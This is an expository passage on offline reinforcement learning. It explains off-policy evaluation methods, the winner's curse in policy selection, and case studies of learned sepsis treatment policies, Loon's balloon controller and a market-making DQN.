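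*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a method that aims to penalise only harmful departures from the data. DOSER adds noise to an action and uses a model trained on the data to remove it. A large reconstruction error marks the action as unusual. A second model then predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is familiar and worth at least as much as the one that follows the best familiar action, DOSER gives the action a bonus. Otherwise, it lowers the action's value.

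On nine walking and running datasets, the full method scored between 0.1 and 4.2 points higher than a version that penalised all unusual actions equally. The average gain was 1.6 points, and several differences were smaller than the variation between runs. So useful actions exist outside the data, but finding them added little on these tasks.

DOSER also depends on a model to predict the results of actions missing from the data, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Another limitation is that the test compares only the next states and ignores the reward for the action itself. Suppose the warehouse robot's data contained no example of working on a charged battery. Working leads to a low battery, a state worth 90, while recharging leads to a charged one, worth 100. The test would label working as harmful, although its 19-point reward makes it the better action.

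The right amount of caution depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the example, B has a value of 6, and C has a value of 11 if its estimate is correct. If C's value is otherwise 0, C is the better choice on average when the chance that its estimate is correct exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If C would instead cause damage, with a value of −100, that chance must exceed 106/111, or about 95 per cent. A fixed threshold or penalty does not reflect this difference unless its designer sets it with the possible damage in mind.

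## Estimating a policy's performance before it is used

A Q-network's highest action value in a starting state is a forecast of the return its greedy policy will get from there. This forecast is poor evidence of how well the policy will do, because the greedy step favours actions whose estimates are too high, as in the optimizer's curse, and the forecast includes the same errors.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies offline on each of several simulated control tasks. They compared the predicted values of the starting states with the returns from 100 test episodes. The predictions were too high on every task. The excess was largest for D4PG, an actor-critic method whose policy can move freely towards the highest estimates, and smallest for plain imitation. On some simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policy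 appeared to be the best but was actually the worst.

The errors can be just as large on real records. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies on a Korean stroke registry in about 450 runs. The networks' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as estimates from fitted Q evaluation, one of the methods explained below.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from records that another policy produced. Its main methods reweight the recorded returns, train a new value function for the policy being evaluated, or combine the two.

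### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Let b be the behaviour policy, π the new policy and G the discounted return of a recorded episode. The episode's weight is a product over its steps,

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …,

and the estimate from n episodes is

(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n.

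The method needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

In a single-decision example, the behaviour policy chooses B 20 per cent of the time, and B always returns 60. To evaluate a policy that always chooses B, importance sampling gives each record of B a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and every other record a weight of 0. If 20 of 100 records contain B, the ordinary importance sampling estimate is 20 × 5 × 60 / 100 = 60. If 25 do, it is 75. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 60 in both cases. It is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns.

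Both versions assume that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. They also need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which must be estimated if people made the decisions. Finally, they assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that human decisions often break this last assumption, because people act on unrecorded information.

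Even when the assumptions hold, the product of ratios can become very large. Voloshin and colleagues compared two changes that raised the largest possible product by the same amount. Longer episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and a bigger difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

### Why greedy policies are hard to evaluate

A greedy policy gives one action in each state a probability of 1 and all others 0. If a recorded episode contains even one action the policy would not have chosen, its weight is zero, so only episodes that match the policy at every step count toward the estimate.

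Suppose the behaviour policy picks the greedy action half the time and episodes last 15 steps. A record matches throughout with probability 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003, and then has a weight of 32,768. Of 20,000 records, 0.61 are expected to match. If every episode under the greedy policy would return 50, these are the possible estimates:

| Matching records | Probability | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
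|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 33% | 82 | 50 |
| 2 | 10% | 164 | 50 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 246 or more | 50 |

Importance sampling is correct on average, but no single estimate is near 50. The weighted version looks perfect here only because all the returns are equal. If the returns varied, it might produce no estimate, and any estimate it did produce would usually depend on only one or two episodes.

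A common remedy is to soften the policy so that it takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and splits ε among the other actions. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give 0.01 as a typical ε. Softening helps less than it seems to, because the softened policy still takes the greedy action at all 15 steps 86 per cent of the time, and most datasets of this size contain no such episodes. With two actions, the around nine records with exactly one mismatch now have a weight of about 285 each, compared with about 28,200 for a record that matches the greedy action at every step.

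A useful check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. In Rhee's stroke data it was 0.21 per cent of 44,894 patients, or about 94, even though each patient's record had only two decision points. The records that match a policy may also be unusual. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients with sepsis matched a learned policy, and their stays were much shorter than usual. They recommend evaluating policies that allow several actions in each state, because these match more of the data. The result then applies to the broader policy, so it is useful only if people will use that policy.

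### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new Q-function for a policy that stays fixed. Its target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action the policy takes in the next state. The estimate is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states. Every recorded transition is usable, even if the rest of its episode doesn't match the policy.

The FQE target contains no maximum over actions, so the action with the latest overestimate isn't automatically selected. The earlier network values recharging a full battery at 96, so the warehouse robot recharges forever and earns nothing. If FQE starts from 96, the new target is 0.9 × 96 = 86.4, then 77.8, and so on towards the correct value of 0. The estimate takes 44 rounds to fall below 1, so stopping early would leave much of the original error.

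However, FQE cannot make up for missing data. If the policy takes actions that are not in the records, the new network has to extrapolate their values, just as the original network did.

Paine and colleagues found that re-evaluation with FQE greatly reduced the overestimates but did not eliminate them, and those for D4PG remained large on the humanoid tasks. Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was best overall. FQE was within 10 per cent of the most accurate method in 23.7 per cent of conditions, compared with 4.7 per cent for the best reweighting method. But on the Atari game Enduro, neither FQE nor any other method of its type was clearly more accurate than averaging the recorded returns.

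The reward can also distort FQE's estimates. Rhee's reward was based on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were at the start. FQE estimated the learned policy's advantage over the physicians' decisions at 0.0069, rising to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration. When Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The subtraction may also remove up to about 27 per cent of a real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the whole 75 per cent fall. The state includes severity, so FQE can in principle adjust for it, but a small error in that adjustment is enough to produce a gain of this size.

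### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a value estimate and uses reweighted records to correct it. For a single decision the formula is

V̂(s) + ρ [ r − R̂(s, a) ],

where R̂ is the predicted reward, V̂ is the prediction for the policy's own action and ρ is the probability ratio. Suppose the model predicts 60 for that action, its true average is 50, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Then ρ is 2 for matching records and 0 for the rest, the average correction is ½ × 2 × (50 − 60) = −10, and the estimate is 50. Now suppose the prediction is correct but someone has misjudged the behaviour policy, so that ρ is 4 instead of 2. The average prediction error is zero, and the estimate is still 50. Either the predictions or the ratios can be wrong, but not both.

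For an episode the estimate is

V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ ρ₀:ₜ [ rₜ + γ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where ρ₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. Records that match for only part of an episode now contribute. In the example with 20,000 records, about 10,000 match for one step, 625 for five, 20 for ten and fewer than one for all 15. The corrections are therefore well supported early in an episode and almost unsupported at its end, where one matching record with a prediction error of 5 points moves the whole estimate by about 8.

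Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods could do worse than FQE alone, especially with little data, random outcomes or an unknown behaviour policy. These methods helped most when the value function was badly unsuited to the problem. One variant, MAGIC, can correct the early steps and rely on the value function for the rest. MAGIC combined with FQE was close to the best method in 30 per cent of conditions.

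More recently, in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a network on thousands of artificial decision problems whose exact policy values they could compute. The network predicts a policy's return from records of a new problem, without further training. It was more accurate than standard estimators when data were scarce and the evaluated policy differed greatly from the one that produced the records. However, the method requires a finite table of states, and its accuracy depends on how closely the new problem resembles the artificial ones.

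### Lower bounds on the return

A high-confidence lower bound is a number that a policy's true return exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that a high predicted value is not enough to justify using a policy, and that such a bound should be computed first.

One way to get a bound is to apply a concentration inequality to the weighted returns X = wG. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses the empirical Bernstein inequality. For weighted returns between 0 and B, it gives

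lower bound = X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where X̄ is the average, V the sample variance and δ the accepted chance of error. With one decision, 20,000 records, a matching probability of one half and a return of 50 for every match, the estimate is 50 and the 95 per cent lower bound is about 49, if returns can range from 0 to 100.

With 15 decisions, B rises from 200 to 3,276,800. The last term alone is about 1,410 points, so the bound is far below zero and uninformative. Bringing the bound within 10 points of the estimate would take about 11 million records.

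Bootstrapping gives narrower, approximate bounds. It draws new datasets at random from the recorded episodes, repeats the estimate on each, and takes a low percentile of the results. This can produce false confidence when data are scarce. If none of the 20,000 records matches the greedy policy, no resampled dataset will contain a match, so ordinary importance sampling returns exactly 0 every time. *Bootstrapping with Models* combines resampling with learned models of the environment. These models can use records that partly match the policy, but they may be systematically wrong.

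*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids the weights by searching among all Q-functions whose Bellman errors are small enough to be consistent with the data. The lowest policy value among them is the lower bound. This works only if the policy's true Q-function is in the class the method searches.

None of these bounds accounts for hidden causes of the decisions or later changes in the environment. The stated confidence level also no longer holds when someone computes many bounds and keeps the highest. With 20 independent bounds, each at 95 per cent, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 64 per cent. Using δ/20 for each bound restores the overall guarantee but makes the bounds lower.

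### Choosing among saved networks and settings

A training run saves many networks, whose greedy actions differ because of policy churn, and trying new settings produces more. Their scores are noisy, so the highest score tends to be too high, which is another case of the optimizer's curse (also called the winner's curse). If ten networks are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score is about 15 points too high on average.

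The original DQN protocol kept the network that scored best during evaluation. Testing that network again on fresh episodes gives a fair estimate of its performance, but not of how well the final network from the same training run would perform. Both the selection and the retest require live evaluation, which may be impossible in a hospital.

In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer would compare models by their errors on held-out data. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this fails for Q-functions. The squared difference between a value and its one-step target averages

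(Bellman error)² + variance of the target,

and the variance depends on the Q-function itself. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100, where the episode ends after one more step. With γ = 0.9, its value is 45.

| Estimates | Action | Poor state | Good state | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 0 | 100 | 1,012.5 |
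| Wrong | 45 | 20 | 80 | 564.5 |

The wrong estimates score better because they make the next state's value more predictable. Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each unsquared error by the difference between two candidate Q-functions and average the results, so that random variation cancels. In this example, the correct estimates score 0 and the wrong ones 200. The full method adds a penalty and rates each candidate by its worst comparison. In their tests, it matched or outperformed a similar earlier method. However, the basic version requires the data to meet a technical condition, and the version without that condition requires importance weights.

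Another option is to rank policies by off-policy estimates on held-out records. Ranking is easier than predicting returns, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not change the order. Paine and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks using FQE on policies that stayed close to the data. The correlation was low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Tang and Wiens found that FQE ranked policies best in a simulated treatment task but took the most computation, so they suggest first discarding weak candidates with a method that needs less computation.

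FQE has its own settings, which practitioners must also choose without knowing the true returns. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg situation in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Choosing a policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another removes the advantage the policy gains from random errors in the first part, but not errors that both parts share. Suppose an action is worth 20 for some patients but is rarely used on them, so two models trained on separate parts of the data both estimate its value from an overall average of 50. If the usual action is worth 40 for these patients, the first model selects the rare action and the second estimates a gain of 10, when the true result is a loss of 20.

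Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, showed the problem by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities. They designed the simulation so that no policy could improve employment over random assignment, but standard model-based evaluation produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation does not prove the published gains false, and one of the research groups has since produced estimates that do not rely on a model. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 used model-based evaluation.

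Importance weighting on held-out records is recommended for data with random assignment and known probabilities. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that takes this evaluation into account when choosing the policy, accepting a lower predicted value for a better chance that the test will show a statistically significant improvement.

### Offline methods tuned with live trials

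Many published scores for offline methods depend on live trials. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most papers report results for the best settings without addressing how to find them. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) tuned its method both with live trials and with an offline rule that preferred low, stable Q-values, and live tuning gave better performance.

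Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, distinguish four procedures:

- training one policy and using it unchanged
- trying several policies live and then choosing one to use
- switching between policies after use begins
- continuing to train one policy on live data

They argue that many papers follow the second procedure without stating how many trials it took. In their protocol, they report performance for each number of trials. They draw eight trained policies at random and try them one episode at a time, using a selection rule that favours policies with high average scores or few trials so far.

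No method did well on all nine datasets. Implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC were the strongest methods overall. Three methods that learn a model of the environment failed to beat plain imitation on any dataset outside simulated walking and running, the only kind of task their developers had originally tested them on.

Running more trials sometimes led to a worse choice of policy at first. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor" policies, which have a lower average return than the best policy but a higher maximum. For example, one policy might always score 60, while each of ten others scores 90 three times in ten and 30 otherwise, averaging 48. After one episode each, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the ten looks better than the steady policy. Repeated trials correct the mistake, but each one requires running a policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

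*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, 2026) uses off-policy estimates only as a starting point and combines further training with selection. An extended version, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains that the method predicts how much each policy could improve and trains the most promising one live. It switches when another policy's optimistic forecast becomes higher. This takes fewer trials than fully training every candidate, but it suits only settings where early mistakes are acceptable.

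### What simulators add

In a simulator, an engineer can run the greedy policy directly, without needing importance weights or logged records that match its actions. The engineer can start episodes in dangerous states that real data rarely contain, and repeat them until random variation hardly matters. This gives an accurate estimate of the policy's return in the simulator, but the estimate's usefulness depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real setting.

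A simulator learned from the same records as the policy has the same gaps. Its predictions there are guesses, and a policy that exploits a favourable guess will do well in every simulated episode. Errors also build up over many steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, only 37 per cent of 100-step simulations contain none. Voloshin and colleagues found that learned models were among the least accurate methods for complex inputs. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, such a model predicted a higher return than would normally result even if no patients died.

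A simulator that experts build from independent knowledge avoids some of these problems, but it can still contain regularities that a policy learns to rely on. For example, DQN's reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong went unnoticed as long as tests used the original game. Varying the simulator's rules and measurements can reveal such reliance, at least for the variations someone thinks to include.

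Agreement between an offline estimate and a simulator is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate if both rest on the same assumptions. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) tests policies in a simulator that follows the same process that generated the artificial training data, and describes the result as evidence of "best-case" transfer.

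Simulators are also useful for testing the evaluation method. An engineer can use a known behaviour policy to generate as many episodes as the real dataset has, then compare each estimate with the true return, in the simulator, of the policy being evaluated. If an estimator is badly wrong in the simulator, where the engineer controls every assumption, there is little reason to trust it on the real records.

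## The record in medicine and other costly settings

A learned policy can do harm even if every value estimate is correct, because the values predict only the reward that the designer chose. Suppose each job on a charged battery causes the warehouse robot 15 points' worth of wear, and the designer left this out of the reward. A network can learn the correct values for the stated reward, and the robot will then alternate between working and recharging forever. With the wear subtracted, that policy is worth 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21 points, while working twice and shutting down would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31.

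This is a reward error, which more data or a more cautious greedy step would not fix. Comparing predicted with actual returns would not reveal it either, since both use the same faulty reward. A value error, by contrast, is a wrong prediction of the stated reward. Real systems can have both errors, and they need different remedies.

### Sepsis treatment as a sequence of choices

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but there is no agreed rule for how much of each a patient needs. Doctors adjust the doses repeatedly and learn the outcome much later, which makes the problem a natural candidate for reinforcement learning.

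Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's data, which covered up to 72 hours, into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups, which served as the states. An action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, for 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

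The AI Clinician uses a table of action values rather than a DQN. It has only 750 states, so Komorowski and colleagues could calculate the table from counts of the recorded transitions, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The policy still takes the highest-valued action in each state, so it is as hard to evaluate as any other greedy policy.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had already trained a Double DQN on 17,898 patients from the same database. Their network takes the patient's measurements directly, without clustering, and outputs a value for each of 25 dose combinations. It earns 15 points if the patient survives intensive care and loses 15 if the patient dies. It also receives a smaller reward at every step:

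r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 tanh(change in lactate)

The SOFA score measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. A further penalty of 0.025 applies if the SOFA score is above zero and does not change.

Frequent rewards make learning easier, but this formula can reward a policy for letting lactate rise sharply and then fall gradually. If lactate rises by 3 units in one step, the policy loses 1.99 points. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three steps, the policy gains 4.57. Lactate is back where it started, yet the policy has gained 2.58 points overall, before discounting. Doses may not control lactate well enough for a policy to exploit this, but accurate values would favour doing so wherever it was possible.

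### What the developers claimed

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions of the AI Clinician on different random selections of the Boston data. They evaluated each on the remaining records with weighted importance sampling, after changing the policy to take its preferred action only 99 per cent of the time. They kept the version with the highest 95 per cent lower bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

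Testing at other hospitals guards against the winner's curse from choosing among 500 versions. It does not guard against errors that both sets of records share, and the size of the estimate suggests that there were some. Gottesman and colleagues checked estimates of this kind by converting them back into death rates. In the second group of hospitals, 16.4 per cent of patients died. With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps per patient, the average in Boston, the doctors' policy should be worth

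0.99¹⁴ × (83.6 − 16.4) = 58,

which is close to the reported 56.9. By the same calculation, a value of 84.5 means that only about 1.4 per cent of patients would die. Even with no discounting it means 7.75 per cent, less than half the actual rate. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to save that many people, so the estimate is probably much too high.

Raghu and colleagues made more modest claims. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest where the difference was zero. This did not hold for the sickest patients, and Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on the policy for them. They also warned that their off-policy value estimates might be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2019 survey, nevertheless credits their 2017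 work with showing that hospital mortality could fall by 1.8 to 3.6 per cent.

### Criticisms from inside and outside

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policy on data from 19,275 patients in the Boston database and used it to test the evaluation methods. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, took part in this work.

They first redrew the plot of mortality against dose difference for two obviously bad policies, one choosing doses at random and the other never treating anyone. Both curves had the same U shape as the learned policy's, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the lowest mortality appears near a dose difference of zero for almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses. Raghu and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a plot that can't be used to distinguish good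 policies from bad ones.

Importance sampling had a similar problem. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy matched hardly any test patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 of 3,855, and those patients' stays lasted an average of 6 steps, compared with the usual 13.

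The recommendations also depended on arbitrary details. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 states and a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. The list of available actions mattered too. A policy that could only decide whether to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than doctors, because ventilation was the only treatment it could choose for patients who needed more care. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the list.

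The most alarming result was that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died. With almost no examples of leaving them untreated, the network had to extrapolate the value of doing so, and the policy chose it because that estimate was the highest. This is the same value error as the robot's estimate of 120 for working on a low battery. The reward correctly favoured survival, so it did not cause the error.

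Unrecorded causes produce another kind of value error. If a doctor gives more of a drug to patients who look worse in a way the records omit, the drug's estimated value will be too low because some of their deaths will be wrongly attributed to it. More records of the same kind would not correct this. Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that factors missing from their 48 variables could have this effect.

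Jeter and colleagues published a separate critique of the AI Clinician. In their own analysis, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician cannot benefit from the same bias, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. The reply rules out a bias towards untreated patients, but the patients who match the AI Clinician's policy could still differ from the rest in other ways.

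Another dispute concerned recommendations that doctors rarely follow. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they chose it 5 per cent of the time or less. Even a rate of 5 per cent at each step provides little evidence about a whole course of treatment, because only one patient in 160,000 would receive the recommended action four steps in a row.

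Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps and suggested systems that respond quickly to falling blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. The 2018 paper mentions another drawback of the steps. Hospitals file laboratory results under the time of the sample, so the AI Clinician sometimes used results that the doctors did not yet have.

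Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which treatments improved short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output but led to worse survival. A policy rewarded for controlling blood pressure could therefore keep it on target and still lead to more deaths, even if its value estimates were perfectly accurate. Rewarding survival avoids this error, but each patient then provides only one reward after many decisions, which makes the values harder to estimate.

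To support their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the results of doctors' usual choices, but weak evidence about a policy that makes different ones. The researchers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

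### When to start vasopressin

A larger study in 2025 addressed a narrower question, when to start vasopressin in septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, but guidelines give little advice on the timing. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for this decision. Its main text does not name the learning algorithm, so it is evidence about learned treatment rules rather than about DQN in particular.

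The design avoids some of the earlier problems. The rule chooses between only two actions, starting vasopressin or not, every hour for up to 120 hours. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived it from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The table compares the rule with what doctors did in this second group.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
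|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |

Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points of reward than the doctors' choices (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctor's choice matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors.

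Still, of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, only 14 per cent received it in the recommended hour. The rule would also give vasopressin to more than half of the patients whose doctors never used it, and those doctors may have had good reasons that the records omit. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

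Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, such a hidden factor would have to be associated with both following the rule and mortality by a factor of 1.46 each. Applying the same formula to the upper end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27, enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A hidden factor of that strength is quite possible in intensive care. However, two checks designed to detect false associations found no statistically significant ones.

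The result also depended on design choices. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. It was also not significant with two-hour steps or when all parts of the reward had equal weight. The reward combined death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin partly replaces norepinephrine, so starting it could earn reward even if the patient gets no better. Of the five parts, norepinephrine dose showed the largest advantage for the rule. This possible reward error does not affect the comparison of death rates, but it could affect which rule the training produced.

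Specialists reacted cautiously to OVISS. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. An online appraisal, The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths.

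Kalimouttou and colleagues did not use the rule to treat any patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

### A balloon controller that flew

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. The balloons could control only their altitude, so they steered by moving to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer, describes in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* how Loon and Google replaced their hand-built controller with a learned one. Bellemare and colleagues published the technical details in *Nature* the same year.

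The controller uses distributional Q-learning to choose between ascending, descending and staying at the same height. It learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In July 2019, engineers tested it in the air by flying one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and another nearby with the old one. The learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer to the target. A second test, over the Pacific, lasted 39 days and almost 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept its balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often and used less power, although Loon had chosen a place where the old controller was known to do very well. Loon then adopted the learned controller for normal operations.

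The balloon and sepsis policies both choose from a short list of actions by estimated long-run reward, but the two problems differ in almost every other way.

| | Sepsis policies | Balloon controller |
|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | records of doctors' decisions | a simulator that could try any action |
| Feedback on a decision | survival, up to 90 days later | position and power use, minute by minute |
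| Evidence of performance | estimates from past records | flights compared with the old controller |
| Cost of a bad decision | possibly a death | lost coverage and wasted power |

The simulator mattered most during training. If the network overestimated an action, the simulated balloon could take it and drift away, providing the missing data on what that action led to. The simulated winds could still differ from real ones, which Candido describes as the main worry before the first flight. Loon could check by flying a real balloon, because one that drifts out of range can often return. A hospital cannot test an unproven dosing policy as freely.

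The balloon's reward was also easier to specify, though imperfect. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a summary by tkukurin (2020), simplifies it to 1 whenever the balloon is within 50 kilometres of its station. This reward is the same at 5 kilometres as at 45, although Candido writes that staying closer gives people a more stable service. In the Pacific, the learned controller approached the station less often than the old one and drifted passively inside the 50-kilometre circle. That saved power, which Loon also valued, so the simplification did little harm in this case.

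### A market maker in one-sided trading

A simulator does not help if it leaves out conditions the policy will later face. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, demonstrated this with a simulated stock exchange. A market maker constantly offers to buy and sell shares, and earns the difference between its two prices. If most traders are buying, it keeps selling and ends up owing shares while the price rises.

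Moret and Lillo trained a distributional DQN that chooses between six ways of placing its two offers. They compared it with GLFT, a standard formula for setting the prices. When buyers and sellers arrived equally often, the DQN earned more on average than GLFT at a similar level of risk. Under a constant imbalance, GLFT lost money once the share of buy orders fell below about 42 per cent or rose above about 58 per cent, while the DQN stayed profitable between roughly 40 and 60 per cent.

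When long one-sided spells followed one another, the DQN repeatedly reached its limit of 8 shares held or owed and suffered large losses. In this test, the share of buy orders changed at random to between 20 and 80 per cent, on average every 60 orders. In the table, 100 is the DQN's average profit in balanced trading.

| Controller | Trading conditions | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
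| Original DQN | balanced | 100 | 10 |
| Original DQN | one-sided spells | −39 | 34 |
| Retrained DQN | one-sided spells | 37 | 11 |

To restore profits, Moret and Lillo trained a new network on one-sided spells. They gave it a running estimate of the direction of trading and how long the current spell had lasted, and a comparison of how soon its buy and sell offers were likely to be filled. They then trained it further, choosing the scenarios with the worst results more often. In two harder tests, this further training raised average profit by another 14 and 17 per cent and reduced its standard deviation by about a quarter. Some of that gain came from training for longer. Compared with the same amount of training on randomly chosen scenarios, the improvement was 9.4 and 7.0 per cent, based on a single training run.

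Errors in the value estimates probably caused much of the original failure. The first network had not been trained on a one-sided spell and could not detect one, so its estimates reflected market conditions that no longer held. The retrained network made money with the same reward formula.

But the reward was also imperfect because it left out changes in the share price after each trade. It counted only the gain at the moment of the trade, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the number of shares held or owed. If the market maker owes 8 shares and the price rises by 10 ticks (the smallest price steps), it loses 80 ticks, while the reward includes only the penalty for owing 8 shares. A policy with accurate values for this reward can therefore lose money if the penalty is too small. Making the penalty five times as large reduced the losses from one-sided trading, but profit still declined.

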